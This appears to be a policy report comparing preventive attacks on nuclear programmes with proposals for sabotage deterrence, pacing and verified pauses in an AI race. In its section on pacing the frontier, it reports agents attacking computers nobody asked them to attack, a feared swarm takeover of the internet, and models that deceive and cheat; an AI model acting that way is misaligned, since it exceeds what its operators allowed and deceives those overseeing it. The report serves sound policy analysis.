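| Iranian raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor, 1980 | Minor damage | Iraq kept inspectors out for a few months |
| Iraqi raids on Iran's Bushehr power station, from 1984 | Varying damage to an unfinished plant | Iran finished it with Russian help |
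| American-led bombing of Iraq, 1991 | Heavy damage to some sites, none to others | Defeat and inspections ended the bomb programme |
| Israeli raid on a Syrian reactor, 2007 | Heavy damage before the reactor had started | Syria bulldozed the site and has not visibly rebuilt it |

The attacks in Norway achieved less than they seem to have. Germany had already decided against an industrial bomb programme, so the attacks delayed reactor research more than they delayed a weapon.

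The record contradicts the simplest version of Bas and Coe's argument, in which the attacker waits until its rival is close to success. *Attacking the Atom* finds that the attacks that worked came well before the threat was imminent. A young programme may depend on one building, whereas a mature one has spare equipment, trained staff and perhaps hidden sites. Bas and Coe's model leaves this out by assuming that the attacker's chance of winning stays the same however long it waits. A real attacker has to weigh the benefits of waiting against the growing difficulty of destroying the target. But attacking early means acting when the evidence is weakest and international law gives the least support.

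### Osirak

In 1975, France agreed to sell Iraq a research reactor called Osirak. Saddam Hussein publicly described the purchase as a step towards an Arab atomic bomb. On 7 June 1981, before the reactor had begun operating, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed it in less than two minutes.

Estimates of how long the attack on Osiraq delayed Iraq's nuclear program range from almost no time to 15 years, which the former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak claimed in 2002. Reiter argues in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* that there was almost no delay. The CIA thought the reactor could have made about one kilogram of plutonium a year, the Iraqis two, the French four and the Israelis eight. A bomb needs at least five kilograms, so Iraq could have had enough for its first in less than a year by the Israeli estimate, but only after at least five years by the CIA's.

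All of those estimates assume that Iraq's work would have gone unnoticed. To make enough material for one bomb, Iraq would have had to move highly radioactive rods about 1,200 separate times, with French technicians at the site every day. France also supplied the fuel and could have cut it off. Reiter concludes that the inspectors and the French would have prevented Iraq from getting a bomb this way. That may be too confident, because the technicians' right of access ran only until 1989 and international inspectors failed to detect Iraq's secret work in the 1980s.

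There is better evidence that the raid intensified Iraq's effort. Saddam released his leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from detention and told him to build a weapon in secret. According to Reiter, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. The spending figure is doubtful, since Hymans puts the cost at about $1 billion, but no one disputes that the programme grew. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm the reactor was in ruins while Iraq worked on a weapon elsewhere.

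The raid also forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enriching uranium, which proved very difficult. By August 1990 it had one working centrifuge, the fast-spinning machine that enriches uranium, and plans for a thousand. Jafar expected enough material for a bomb by 1993 or 1994. Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak*, calls the effects mixed because the attack led Iraq to start a covert weapons programme but pushed it onto a slower technical route. She places Iraq on the threshold of a nuclear capability ten years after the raid, which seems to overstate its progress, given that it had only one working centrifuge. The 1991 war and the inspections that followed ended the effort.

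The target's extra effort after a raid can matter more than the delay. In the earlier example, A gets 1 per period until B has the technology and 0.6 afterwards. Suppose B has a 10 percent chance of success each period and A has ruled out a full war. A raid that stops B for five periods, and changes nothing else, adds about 1.2 to the total value of A's position. If B then works harder and doubles its chance to 20 percent, the raid adds only about 0.3. If B doubles its chance and the delay is only three periods, A ends up worse off than if it had never attacked, even if the raid cost it nothing.

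*Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a Belfer Center policy brief by Braut-Hegghammer, suggests that the risk that an attack will speed up a weapons program grows with the target's nuclear expertise. A state with little nuclear industry may find rebuilding too expensive and give up, as Syria seems to have done. A state that already knows how to produce bomb material can rebuild faster, and the attack gives it a new reason to want a deterrent. The brief named Iran as a country where an attack could have this effect.

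### Iran, from Stuxnet to the strikes of 2026

The first well-known attack on Iran's enrichment programme was Stuxnet, a malicious computer program. Security researchers discovered it in 2010, after it had damaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant. Journalists and most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, but neither country has admitted responsibility. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that Stuxnet may have destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at the plant.

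American officials privately claimed that Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear programme by 18 months to two years. The analyst Ivanka Barzashka disputed this in 2013, pointing out that Iran's output of enriched uranium kept rising during the period of the attack. Iran replaced the broken centrifuges within months and improved its computer security. Stuxnet killed nobody and did not start a war, so it was much less harmful than an air raid, but it did not end the programme or make an obvious difference to Iran's wish to have one.

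In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an air attack on Iran was less likely than the press implied, because neither Israel nor the United States had fought a direct war with it. They also doubted that an attack would work, because Iran had spread its facilities over many sites, might have secret ones, and had enough skilled people to rebuild. Their reason for thinking an attack less likely no longer held after Israel and Iran exchanged direct strikes in 2024. On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States joined nine days later.

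The 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). President Trump said it had obliterated them. An early American intelligence assessment put the delay at a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated up to two years. Both figures are hard to interpret because American intelligence had judged earlier that year that Iran was not building a weapon. The strikes set back Iran's ability to build one, but nobody knows when, or whether, it would have tried.

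By March 2026 the United States and Israel were bombing Iran again. Five months into that campaign, Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reported that important sites were badly damaged but that Iran might still have enough enriched uranium for up to ten bombs after further processing. Before the first strikes, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. Weapons usually need uranium enriched to about 90 percent, and most of the work needed to reach that level is done by 60 percent.

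The attacks also left outsiders knowing much less about Iran's nuclear activities. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA planned to inspect it on 13 June, the day the bombing began. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. Inspectors have not returned to any of the bombed sites. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Iran told the agency talks on monitoring could not go ahead while the American president was threatening new attacks.

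This is close to the trap that Debs and Monteiro describe. The threat of attack keeps inspectors out, and their absence makes the programme look more dangerous, which strengthens the case for attacking. Much of the suspicion now centres on Pickaxe Mountain, a deeply buried tunnel complex near Natanz. Trump said in July that the United States would bomb it (Los Angeles Times, *Trump says U.S. will bomb Pickaxe Mountain*, 2026). On 26 November he said it would be the target if American strikes resumed, but that Iran could still make a deal (The Jerusalem Post, *Pickaxe Mountain will be target if US strikes Iran again*).

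Some evidence suggests that the attacks have hardened Iran's position. In July, American intelligence analysts thought the attacks were unlikely to soften its negotiating terms, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran's Negotiating Position* (2026). In November, a former adviser to Iran's supreme leader said the country might enrich uranium to 90 percent for propulsion systems. But that was not an official decision, and Stephen N R's *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb while inspectors are kept out?* reports no verified evidence that Iran has moved towards a bomb.

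Iran may be taking its time. The Washington Institute points out that Iraq needed about a year after 1981 to decide how to proceed. Iran might also prefer small hidden workshops to another large plant. Seventeen months after the first strikes, it has no known weapon. The United States and Israel have gained some delay, but so far they have had to keep attacking or threatening to attack to maintain it.

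### The proposal to deter an AI takeover by sabotage

Some strategists want to use the threat of such attacks to prevent a race to superintelligence. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that a state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligent AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Rivals could begin with spying and covert interference and, in the extreme case, physically attack data centres. In their view, the expectation of sabotage should deter every state from trying.

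Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They think it already roughly describes the position of the leading AI powers. To make it more stable, they recommend that governments build data centres away from cities, make it easier for rivals to check what a project is doing, and spell out how they would escalate.

In Bas and Coe's main example, the state that has the technology attacks the one that lacks it. Under MAIM, nobody has superintelligence yet, and the state that expects to come second would attack. Bas and Coe also show that a state may go to war before either side has a technology if it expects the other to get it first. They cite the Six-Day War of 1967, when Israel was much closer to the bomb than Egypt and may have feared an Egyptian attack on its reactor. Historians dispute how much this contributed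 to the war.

In a version of the earlier example, two states are evenly matched today, but either would win a war nine times in ten if it alone had superintelligence, and whichever developed it first would attack the other to stay ahead. With the same costs and discount factor as before, the laggard attacks if the leader's chance of developing superintelligence in each period is more than about eight percentage points above its own. A leader with a 12 percent chance and a laggard with an 8 percent chance stay at peace, but the laggard attacks if export controls cut its chance to 2 percent.

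Slowing a rival therefore gives a state that already has the technology less reason to attack, but when neither state has it, the one being slowed has more reason to attack. American chip controls could give China such a reason if Beijing came to believe that superintelligence was near and that China would lose the race to build it.

Whether the threat would deter anyone depends on what rivals can see. Large data centres are easy to find because they cover huge sites and use as much electricity as a city, but their purpose is hard to judge from outside. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in 2025 that MAIM has an observability problem. A state that watches chips and buildings could miss an advance in methods or mistake ordinary growth for a bid for dominance. Developers can also use a new model internally before releasing it, so rivals may not know how capable it is.

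Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that states do not need certainty before they act. Large AI projects employ many people and leave plenty of evidence for spies to find, and governments have long relied on deterrence with imperfect information. This answer is reasonable for American companies, which have leaked before, but weaker for a secret government project. States that act on less certainty will also attack harmless projects more often.

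Sabotage also has to set the project back. Destroying a data centre would slow it, since advanced chips are scarce and a replacement could take a year or more. But the owner can keep a copy of the model's weights at another site, and the engineers keep what they have learned. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who writes on AI policy, doubted in 2025 that sabotage would reliably stop a determined state. Defenders of MAIM can answer that a rival could attack again whenever the project restarted. Iran's experience suggests that this could mean years of repeated strikes, even against a state that has no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

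States would also need to know what would trigger an attack. A nuclear programme has fairly clear markers, such as 90 percent enrichment or a test explosion. Recursive self-improvement, the step that Hendrycks and colleagues most want to deter, has no such marker. Developers already use AI to help write the code for new models, and the human share of the work could shrink gradually. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to superintelligence, argued that rivals would have to set an earlier threshold, because waiting for self-improvement to begin could leave too little time to act.

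Hendrycks and Khoja think states can tolerate some ambiguity, as they did during the Cold War. But most Cold War threats concerned unusual acts, such as invading an ally. An AI company can approach a vague limit by doing its normal work, without its government deciding anything.

In 2025, RAND analysts Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Mutual assured destruction threatens retaliation after an attack, so a state that does nothing is safe, whereas MAIM requires a state to strike first, possibly on a guess. The target might also retaliate. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and although the Soviet Union considered bombing China's nuclear sites in 1969, no nuclear power has bombed another's nuclear programme. Covert sabotage is less likely to start a war, but it is hard for a state to make a clear threat in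 advance if it can carry out that threat only in secret. Rendall and colleagues fear that an AI race could lead to war, and a policy of sabotage would add another way for a war to start.

The threat of attack or sabotage is most credible against a project that needs one or two enormous data centres for many months, because rivals could find these and would gain significant time by disabling them. It is much weaker against a project that can spread its work over many sites or that depends mainly on a new idea. Either way, the threat deters a state only if that state believes it will be safe from attack if it holds back. Debs and Monteiro's reasoning implies that rivals must then be able to see that it is holding back. Governments that gave each other enough access to see this would already have much of the inspection they needed for an agreed limit.

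## What a temporary lead is worth, and when rivals can agree to slow down

Leading states have often gained time through racing, denial and sabotage, but rarely a lasting monopoly. How much money a state should spend and how much danger it should accept to gain that time depend on how long the lead lasts and what the state can do with it.

### How the lag sets the prize

If a lead gives a state a steady benefit worth *b* a month, such as extra export earnings, and its rival catches up after *L* months, the lead is worth *b* × *L*. At $1 billion a month, a two-year lead is worth $24 billion and an eight-month lead $8 billion, so it makes sense to spend $10 billion to win the longer lead but not the shorter one.

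Faster diffusion therefore makes racing less attractive. In the earlier race between two states, racing gave a state an advantage of 10 and was worthwhile if the state valued a loss to its rival at more than 47 percent of an equal gain for itself. If faster diffusion cut the advantage to 5 while the cost and the danger stayed the same, that threshold would rise to 76 percent.

Whether a leader can extend its lead by speeding up also depends on why the rival is close behind. If the rival mostly copies the leader, speeding up gives it better work to copy and gains the leader little extra time. If the rival has a strong programme of its own, as both superpowers had with missiles in the 1950s, speeding up lengthens the lead.

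The benefit of a lead may not be steady, however, when the technology is improving fast. If both sides' capability doubles every *d* months, a follower *L* months behind trails by a factor of:

2^(L/d)

| Capability doubles every | Follower 4 months behind | Follower 8 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| 7 months | 1.5 times | 2.2 times |
| 3.5 months | 2.2 times | 4.9 times |
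| 2 months | 4 times | 16 times |

A short lag can therefore matter more than a long one. A follower that cut its lag from eight months to four would still fall further behind in capability if capability began doubling every two months instead of every seven. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reports figures from METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. The length of the tasks that AI agents could complete reliably had been doubling about every seven months, and by April 2026 it was doubling every three to four. But a model that can handle a task five times as long is not necessarily five times as useful to an army.

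If only the leader speeds up, the lag in months can miss most of the growth in its advantage. Suppose the follower is eight months behind when the leader starts to progress twice as fast. Over the next year, the leader makes 24 months' worth of progress at the old pace and the follower makes 12, so the gap grows from eight months' worth to 20. But the leader passed the follower's current level only ten months ago, so the measured lag has grown by only two months.

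Even a large lead in capability may not be decisive. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* contrasts nuclear weapons, which a state either has or lacks, with stealth bombers, without which America's rivals merely had somewhat worse aircraft. It predicts that AI will resemble the bomber unless progress becomes so fast that a few months bring several new technologies at once. To make a temporary lead permanent, the leader would have to use it to do something its rival could not undo, such as disabling the rival's weapons. The United States did not do this during the four years when it alone had atomic bombs.

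### Would self-improving AI make a lead decisive?

Rhodium Group describes two American camps that disagree about whether AI is about to become an exception. Anthropic thinks full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human help, could give the leader a decisive advantage, whereas Nvidia's Jensen Huang expects gradual effects. Rhodium Group treats self-improvement as a spectrum, since developers have used AI for years to write code and tune chips. It thinks the full form is not yet possible but may be near.

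These positions differ on whether the leader's capability will keep doubling faster, which greatly affects the size of its lead. Suppose that capability doubles every four months and the follower is eight months behind. If the pace never changes, the follower always trails by a factor of four. If each of the leader's doublings instead takes half as long as the one before, the leader completes five of them in under eight months. It is then 32 times as capable as when it started, shortly before the follower reaches that starting level.

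The best evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from inside Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR concluded that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the change, and it saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) leads to superintelligence within a year.

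Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

How far the acceleration can go depends partly on chips, because researchers have to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress is proportional to:

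(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If compute stays fixed, doubling the pace of progress takes about 3.5 times as much research labour, and increasing it tenfold takes about 66 times as much. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers became more productive would also buy more compute for them. If so, AI accounts for less than half of the speed-up at Anthropic, compared with METR's estimate of 80 percent.

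In that model, the need for compute makes acceleration more expensive but never stops it. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks it plausible that a shortage of compute for experiments sets a firmer limit, capping progress at several times today's pace. Some better methods may also appear only when developers train larger models, and adding researchers alone cannot speed that up. Davidson finds the evidence for an accelerating feedback loop stronger than before but far from overwhelming.

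A second source of evidence is OpenAI's pretraining loss, which the company published in November. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before it is trained to carry out tasks. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses 13 OpenAI models, all tested on the same sample of the company's code. On the logarithmic scale that OpenAI uses, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then about seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year.

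The forum post *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for about two years. When it solved the problem around March 2026, it could apply two years of accumulated ideas and unused compute almost at once. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart, which fits this account. The sample of code was also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it.

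A backlog at OpenAI would not explain the faster progress at Anthropic, which METR measured differently. The case that AI progress sped up in 2026 is therefore much stronger than the case that it will keep speeding up. OpenAI's next few models should help show whether it will, because if the company was only working through a backlog, its models' loss should soon go back to falling slowly.

Putting a better model to work takes chips, factories and trained people. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination, and why people who predict this say so little about manufacturing, energy and logistics. The history of electricity gives reason to ask, since factories took decades to reorganise around the electric motor. An AI that could direct its own deployment might need much less time, but someone would still have to build the machines.

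Deployment favours the country with more chips, even if its models are no better. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Avi Parrack argues that the real American advantage over China is having about nine times as much compute, rather than a research lead of a few months. With more compute, a country can run more AI systems to do research, and more to work in the economy and the armed forces. If extra copies could fully replace extra ability, nine times as many would be worth about three doublings, or roughly a year of progress at one doubling every four months. But extra copies often can't replace ability. For example, nine average mathematicians may never prove a theorem that one great mathematician could.

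### Slowing down at home while denying chips to China

A leader can use its time to get stronger, or give up some of its lead to make the technology safer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed the second course in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he gives two reasons for changing his mind. AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei thought a more capable swarm might be able to take over much of the internet within six to 12 months.

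Amodei argues that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. Current models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can study how this happens and how to prevent it. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the danger.

Under the plan, AI companies would first let outside evaluators work inside them. Democratic countries would next agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) adds an outline for legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei still rejects a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first.

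Amodei wants to use some of the American lead to slow AI development, while protecting that lead by denying China compute. In his September essay, he asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and rented compute. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry reacted angrily.

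Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but asks how China would react if the United States got the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. A government that expects to become helpless has a strong reason to hurry and neglect safety. It may even have a reason to attack, as in models of preventive war. China was pursuing self-reliance before the controls, so tighter controls may not make it try much harder, but they would make an American promise of restraint harder to believe.

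The plan also gives China little reason to cooperate. Amodei wants coordination with Beijing while "holding the line on export controls", so Washington could not offer chips in exchange for limits on Chinese development. China would have to accept both a worse position and inspections. It might still agree if it feared an AI disaster enough, but it would probably expect something in return. Anthropic would benefit commercially from weaker Chinese competitors, although that does not make the argument wrong.

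### The gap that would remain

Whether the United States can safely slow down depends on how fast China would advance if it did. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer separate what China's developers achieve with their own compute, people and data from what they get from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and the use of American models in their research. If American progress slowed, China's developers would also get less from the United States. They think distillation deserves the most attention because it may contribute a lot and is comparatively easy to stop.

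AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that Chinese companies would have less to copy if American companies had less capable models. The leader might therefore lose less by slowing down alone than the published lags suggest. *America First* points out a tension in the usual American argument, because people who say that China depends heavily on American models also warn that it would overtake the United States if American companies slowed down.

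Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, turns the idea into a model. A follower's progress each month has two parts:

own research + δ × (gap between leader and follower)

The second part is diffusion, in which the follower learns from the leader. With δ at about 0.11, this closes about 11 percent of the gap each month. If the leader stops, the follower slows down as it catches up because it has less left to learn. In Gan's main example, a follower six months behind gets 81 percent of its initial progress from diffusion and takes 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped.

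Gan took both the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then calculated how much diffusion would make the two consistent. The 12 months is therefore an assumption, not a finding about China. The catch-up time depends heavily on the follower's resources. A follower with as much compute as the leader, but still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months.

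The same scenario assumes that going from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms every human expert would take 18 months at full speed and carry a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A 12-month pause for safety research would cut this to about 40 percent. These numbers are also guesses, but someone who believed them would gladly give up a year's lead for such a pause.

The timing of a slowdown also matters. Gan finds that some domestic safety rules reduce the chance that the leader causes a catastrophe but raise the overall chance of one. For example, a cap on monthly risk slows the leader mostly late in the race, when its systems are most dangerous. This gives a racing follower time to catch up, and the follower's systems are just as dangerous and less well understood. Rules that spread the delay more evenly avoid some of this problem.

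All these estimates assume that the follower has to do its own work. If it could steal the leader's best model, the lead would disappear at once. *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) argues that American companies should therefore not push ahead until they can keep out a hostile state. In July 2026 a security start-up called Hacktron broke into OpenAI by taking control of two employees' accounts. Hacktron did not steal model weights, but a foreign intelligence agency has far more people and patience than a start-up.

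### Who loses time when a developer withholds a model

A developer can also try to preserve a lead by not publishing a model's weights. Commey models how long this delays capable adversaries, such as foreign intelligence services, and ordinary defenders, such as people who maintain free software. Each looks for a substitute and has a constant chance of finding one, at a rate of λ a year, so the average wait is 1/λ years. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for the adversaries and 0.70 for the defenders, which give average waits of about 13 and 17 months.

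The chance that a group still has no substitute after *t* years is:

e^(−λt)

After one year this is 39 percent for the adversaries and 50 percent for the defenders. Publishing the model at the start would therefore have helped the defenders more, if both groups could use it equally well. With these rates, that holds as long as the model is at least 78 percent as useful to defenders as to adversaries.

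This does not show that the developer should publish, because a release also helps petty criminals, cannot be undone, and may give attackers more power to do harm than it gives defenders to prevent it. Commey compares four policies: controlled access, early access for selected defenders followed by publication, publication with safeguards, and publication with few restrictions. Each is best under some plausible set of parameter values, and the results depend heavily on which sets Commey allows.

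The model can also be used to judge how long a head start for selected defenders should last. If they need three months on average to install their protections, and adversaries progress at Commey's rate, a three-month head start lets defenders finish in time in about 57 percent of cases, and a six-month one in about 74 percent. An unlimited head start raises this only to 81 percent, because adversaries sometimes find a substitute first. Extending the head start beyond the first few months therefore adds little for these defenders, and helping them work faster may do more.

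### The Franck Report and the Baruch Plan

In June 1945, before the United States had tested an atomic bomb, a committee of Manhattan Project scientists in Chicago sent the government a report on the bomb's political consequences. The Franck Report, named after the committee's chair, the physicist James Franck, and also signed by Leó Szilárd, argued that the United States could not prevent an arms race by keeping secrets or buying up the world's uranium. It estimated that other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight or ten to draw level if the United States kept working hard. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the report.

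The committee also doubted that a larger arsenal would make the United States safe. The country's people and industry were concentrated in a few big cities, so a rival with far fewer bombs could still do terrible damage. A tenfold lead in bombs is therefore worth much less once the rival has enough to do that damage.

The committee concluded that the United States should seek international control early, while it still had something to offer. It advised against a surprise attack on Japan because it would damage the trust needed for an agreement, and proposed demonstrating the bomb to foreign observers at an uninhabited site. It added that secrecy would at least delay the start of the race if agreement proved impossible. The committee did not know how much Soviet spies had already learned. The government's scientific advisers saw no acceptable alternative to using the bomb on Japan.

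The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946. A group led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal recommended an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous step, from uranium mines to the plants that made bomb material. Any national plant of that kind would be a violation, so inspectors would not have to judge whether its purpose was peaceful. Bernard Baruch presented a version of this plan to the United Nations in June and added a rule that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment.

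The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on whether disarmament or controls should come first. Under the Baruch Plan, the United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its programme while the Americans still had bombs. The Soviet Union wanted every country to ban and destroy nuclear weapons first and settle the controls later, which would have required the United States to disarm before it could check what the Soviet Union was doing. On 25 December 1946 Soviet scientists started their first reactor. Days later, the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not take effect without Soviet consent.

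Better terms might not have saved it. Stalin was determined to have a bomb, and inspections would have exposed much more than nuclear work in a closed society. The failure also reveals a weakness in the Franck Report's argument. A short monopoly gives the leader a reason to bargain early, because it will soon lose what it offers to give up. But the rival also knows the monopoly will be short, and may prefer to wait a few years and negotiate as an equal.

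### What inspectors would have to catch

When rivals agree to slow down, each needs enough warning to respond if the other cheats. In Gan's model of an AI pause, both countries stop improving their AI systems but continue safety research, and either could secretly resume development. The agreement can last if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating.

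Such an agreement becomes harder to sustain over time because chips keep improving and data centres keep growing. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, which doubles the pace of research every year. A cheating follower would need 12 months to reach the frozen frontier at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months two years later. Once the warning time falls below about 6.9 months, the agreement is no longer worth what it takes to deter cheating. In the main example, this happens 18.9 months into the pause.

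Cooperation can last 25.5 months instead of 18.9 if both countries carry out safety research that the other can verify. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the original 18.9 months to 31.8, but doubling it makes cooperation unworkable from the start. Countries that are more alike also have less warning. A follower with as much compute as the leader would need about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

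The dates depend on invented payoffs and are not forecasts. Gan also points out that the model still has a stable outcome in which both countries race, so a workable agreement might never begin. But the mechanism is convincing, and it creates a problem for long pauses. In the AI Futures Project's Plan A, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029 and stop frontier development from 2035 to 2040. That 60-month pause is almost twice as long as the longest of these periods.

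Freezing the growth of compute during the pause would remove the cause of the shrinking warning time. Plan A already has each side declare its compute, with inspectors counting chips, auditing data centres and confining training to approved sites. But a freeze would also preserve the compute gap, and China might refuse to make its disadvantage permanent. It also would not stop researchers from finding ways to get more out of the same chips.

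An agreement therefore needs some way to measure the models themselves. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies promise not to cross certain limits, based partly on pretraining loss, until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026) responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing Anthropic's loss curve, but argued that pretraining loss has drawbacks as a basis for limits. It doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later training that teaches a model to solve problems and carry out tasks, so a developer could stay within the limit and still make its model much more dangerous.

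Inspectors would also need access that may help a rival. Anthropic said it redacted some of METR's findings because they risked speeding up other developers, even though it had invited METR in as an evaluator. A Chinese inspector in an American laboratory, or an American one in Shenzhen, would cause far more alarm. Gan's model omits this risk because it counts only the resources that monitoring uses. METR's experience suggests one arrangement that might work, in which a body trusted by both Washington and Beijing sees the secret evidence and publishes only its conclusions, though such a body would be difficult to find.

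The two governments have made only a small start. Before their AI dialogue in September 2026, the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* urged them to define their most urgent safety concerns and share some research. That month the White House announced steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. In November, days before President Trump left to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the US issued its new rule against renting chips to Chinese companies.
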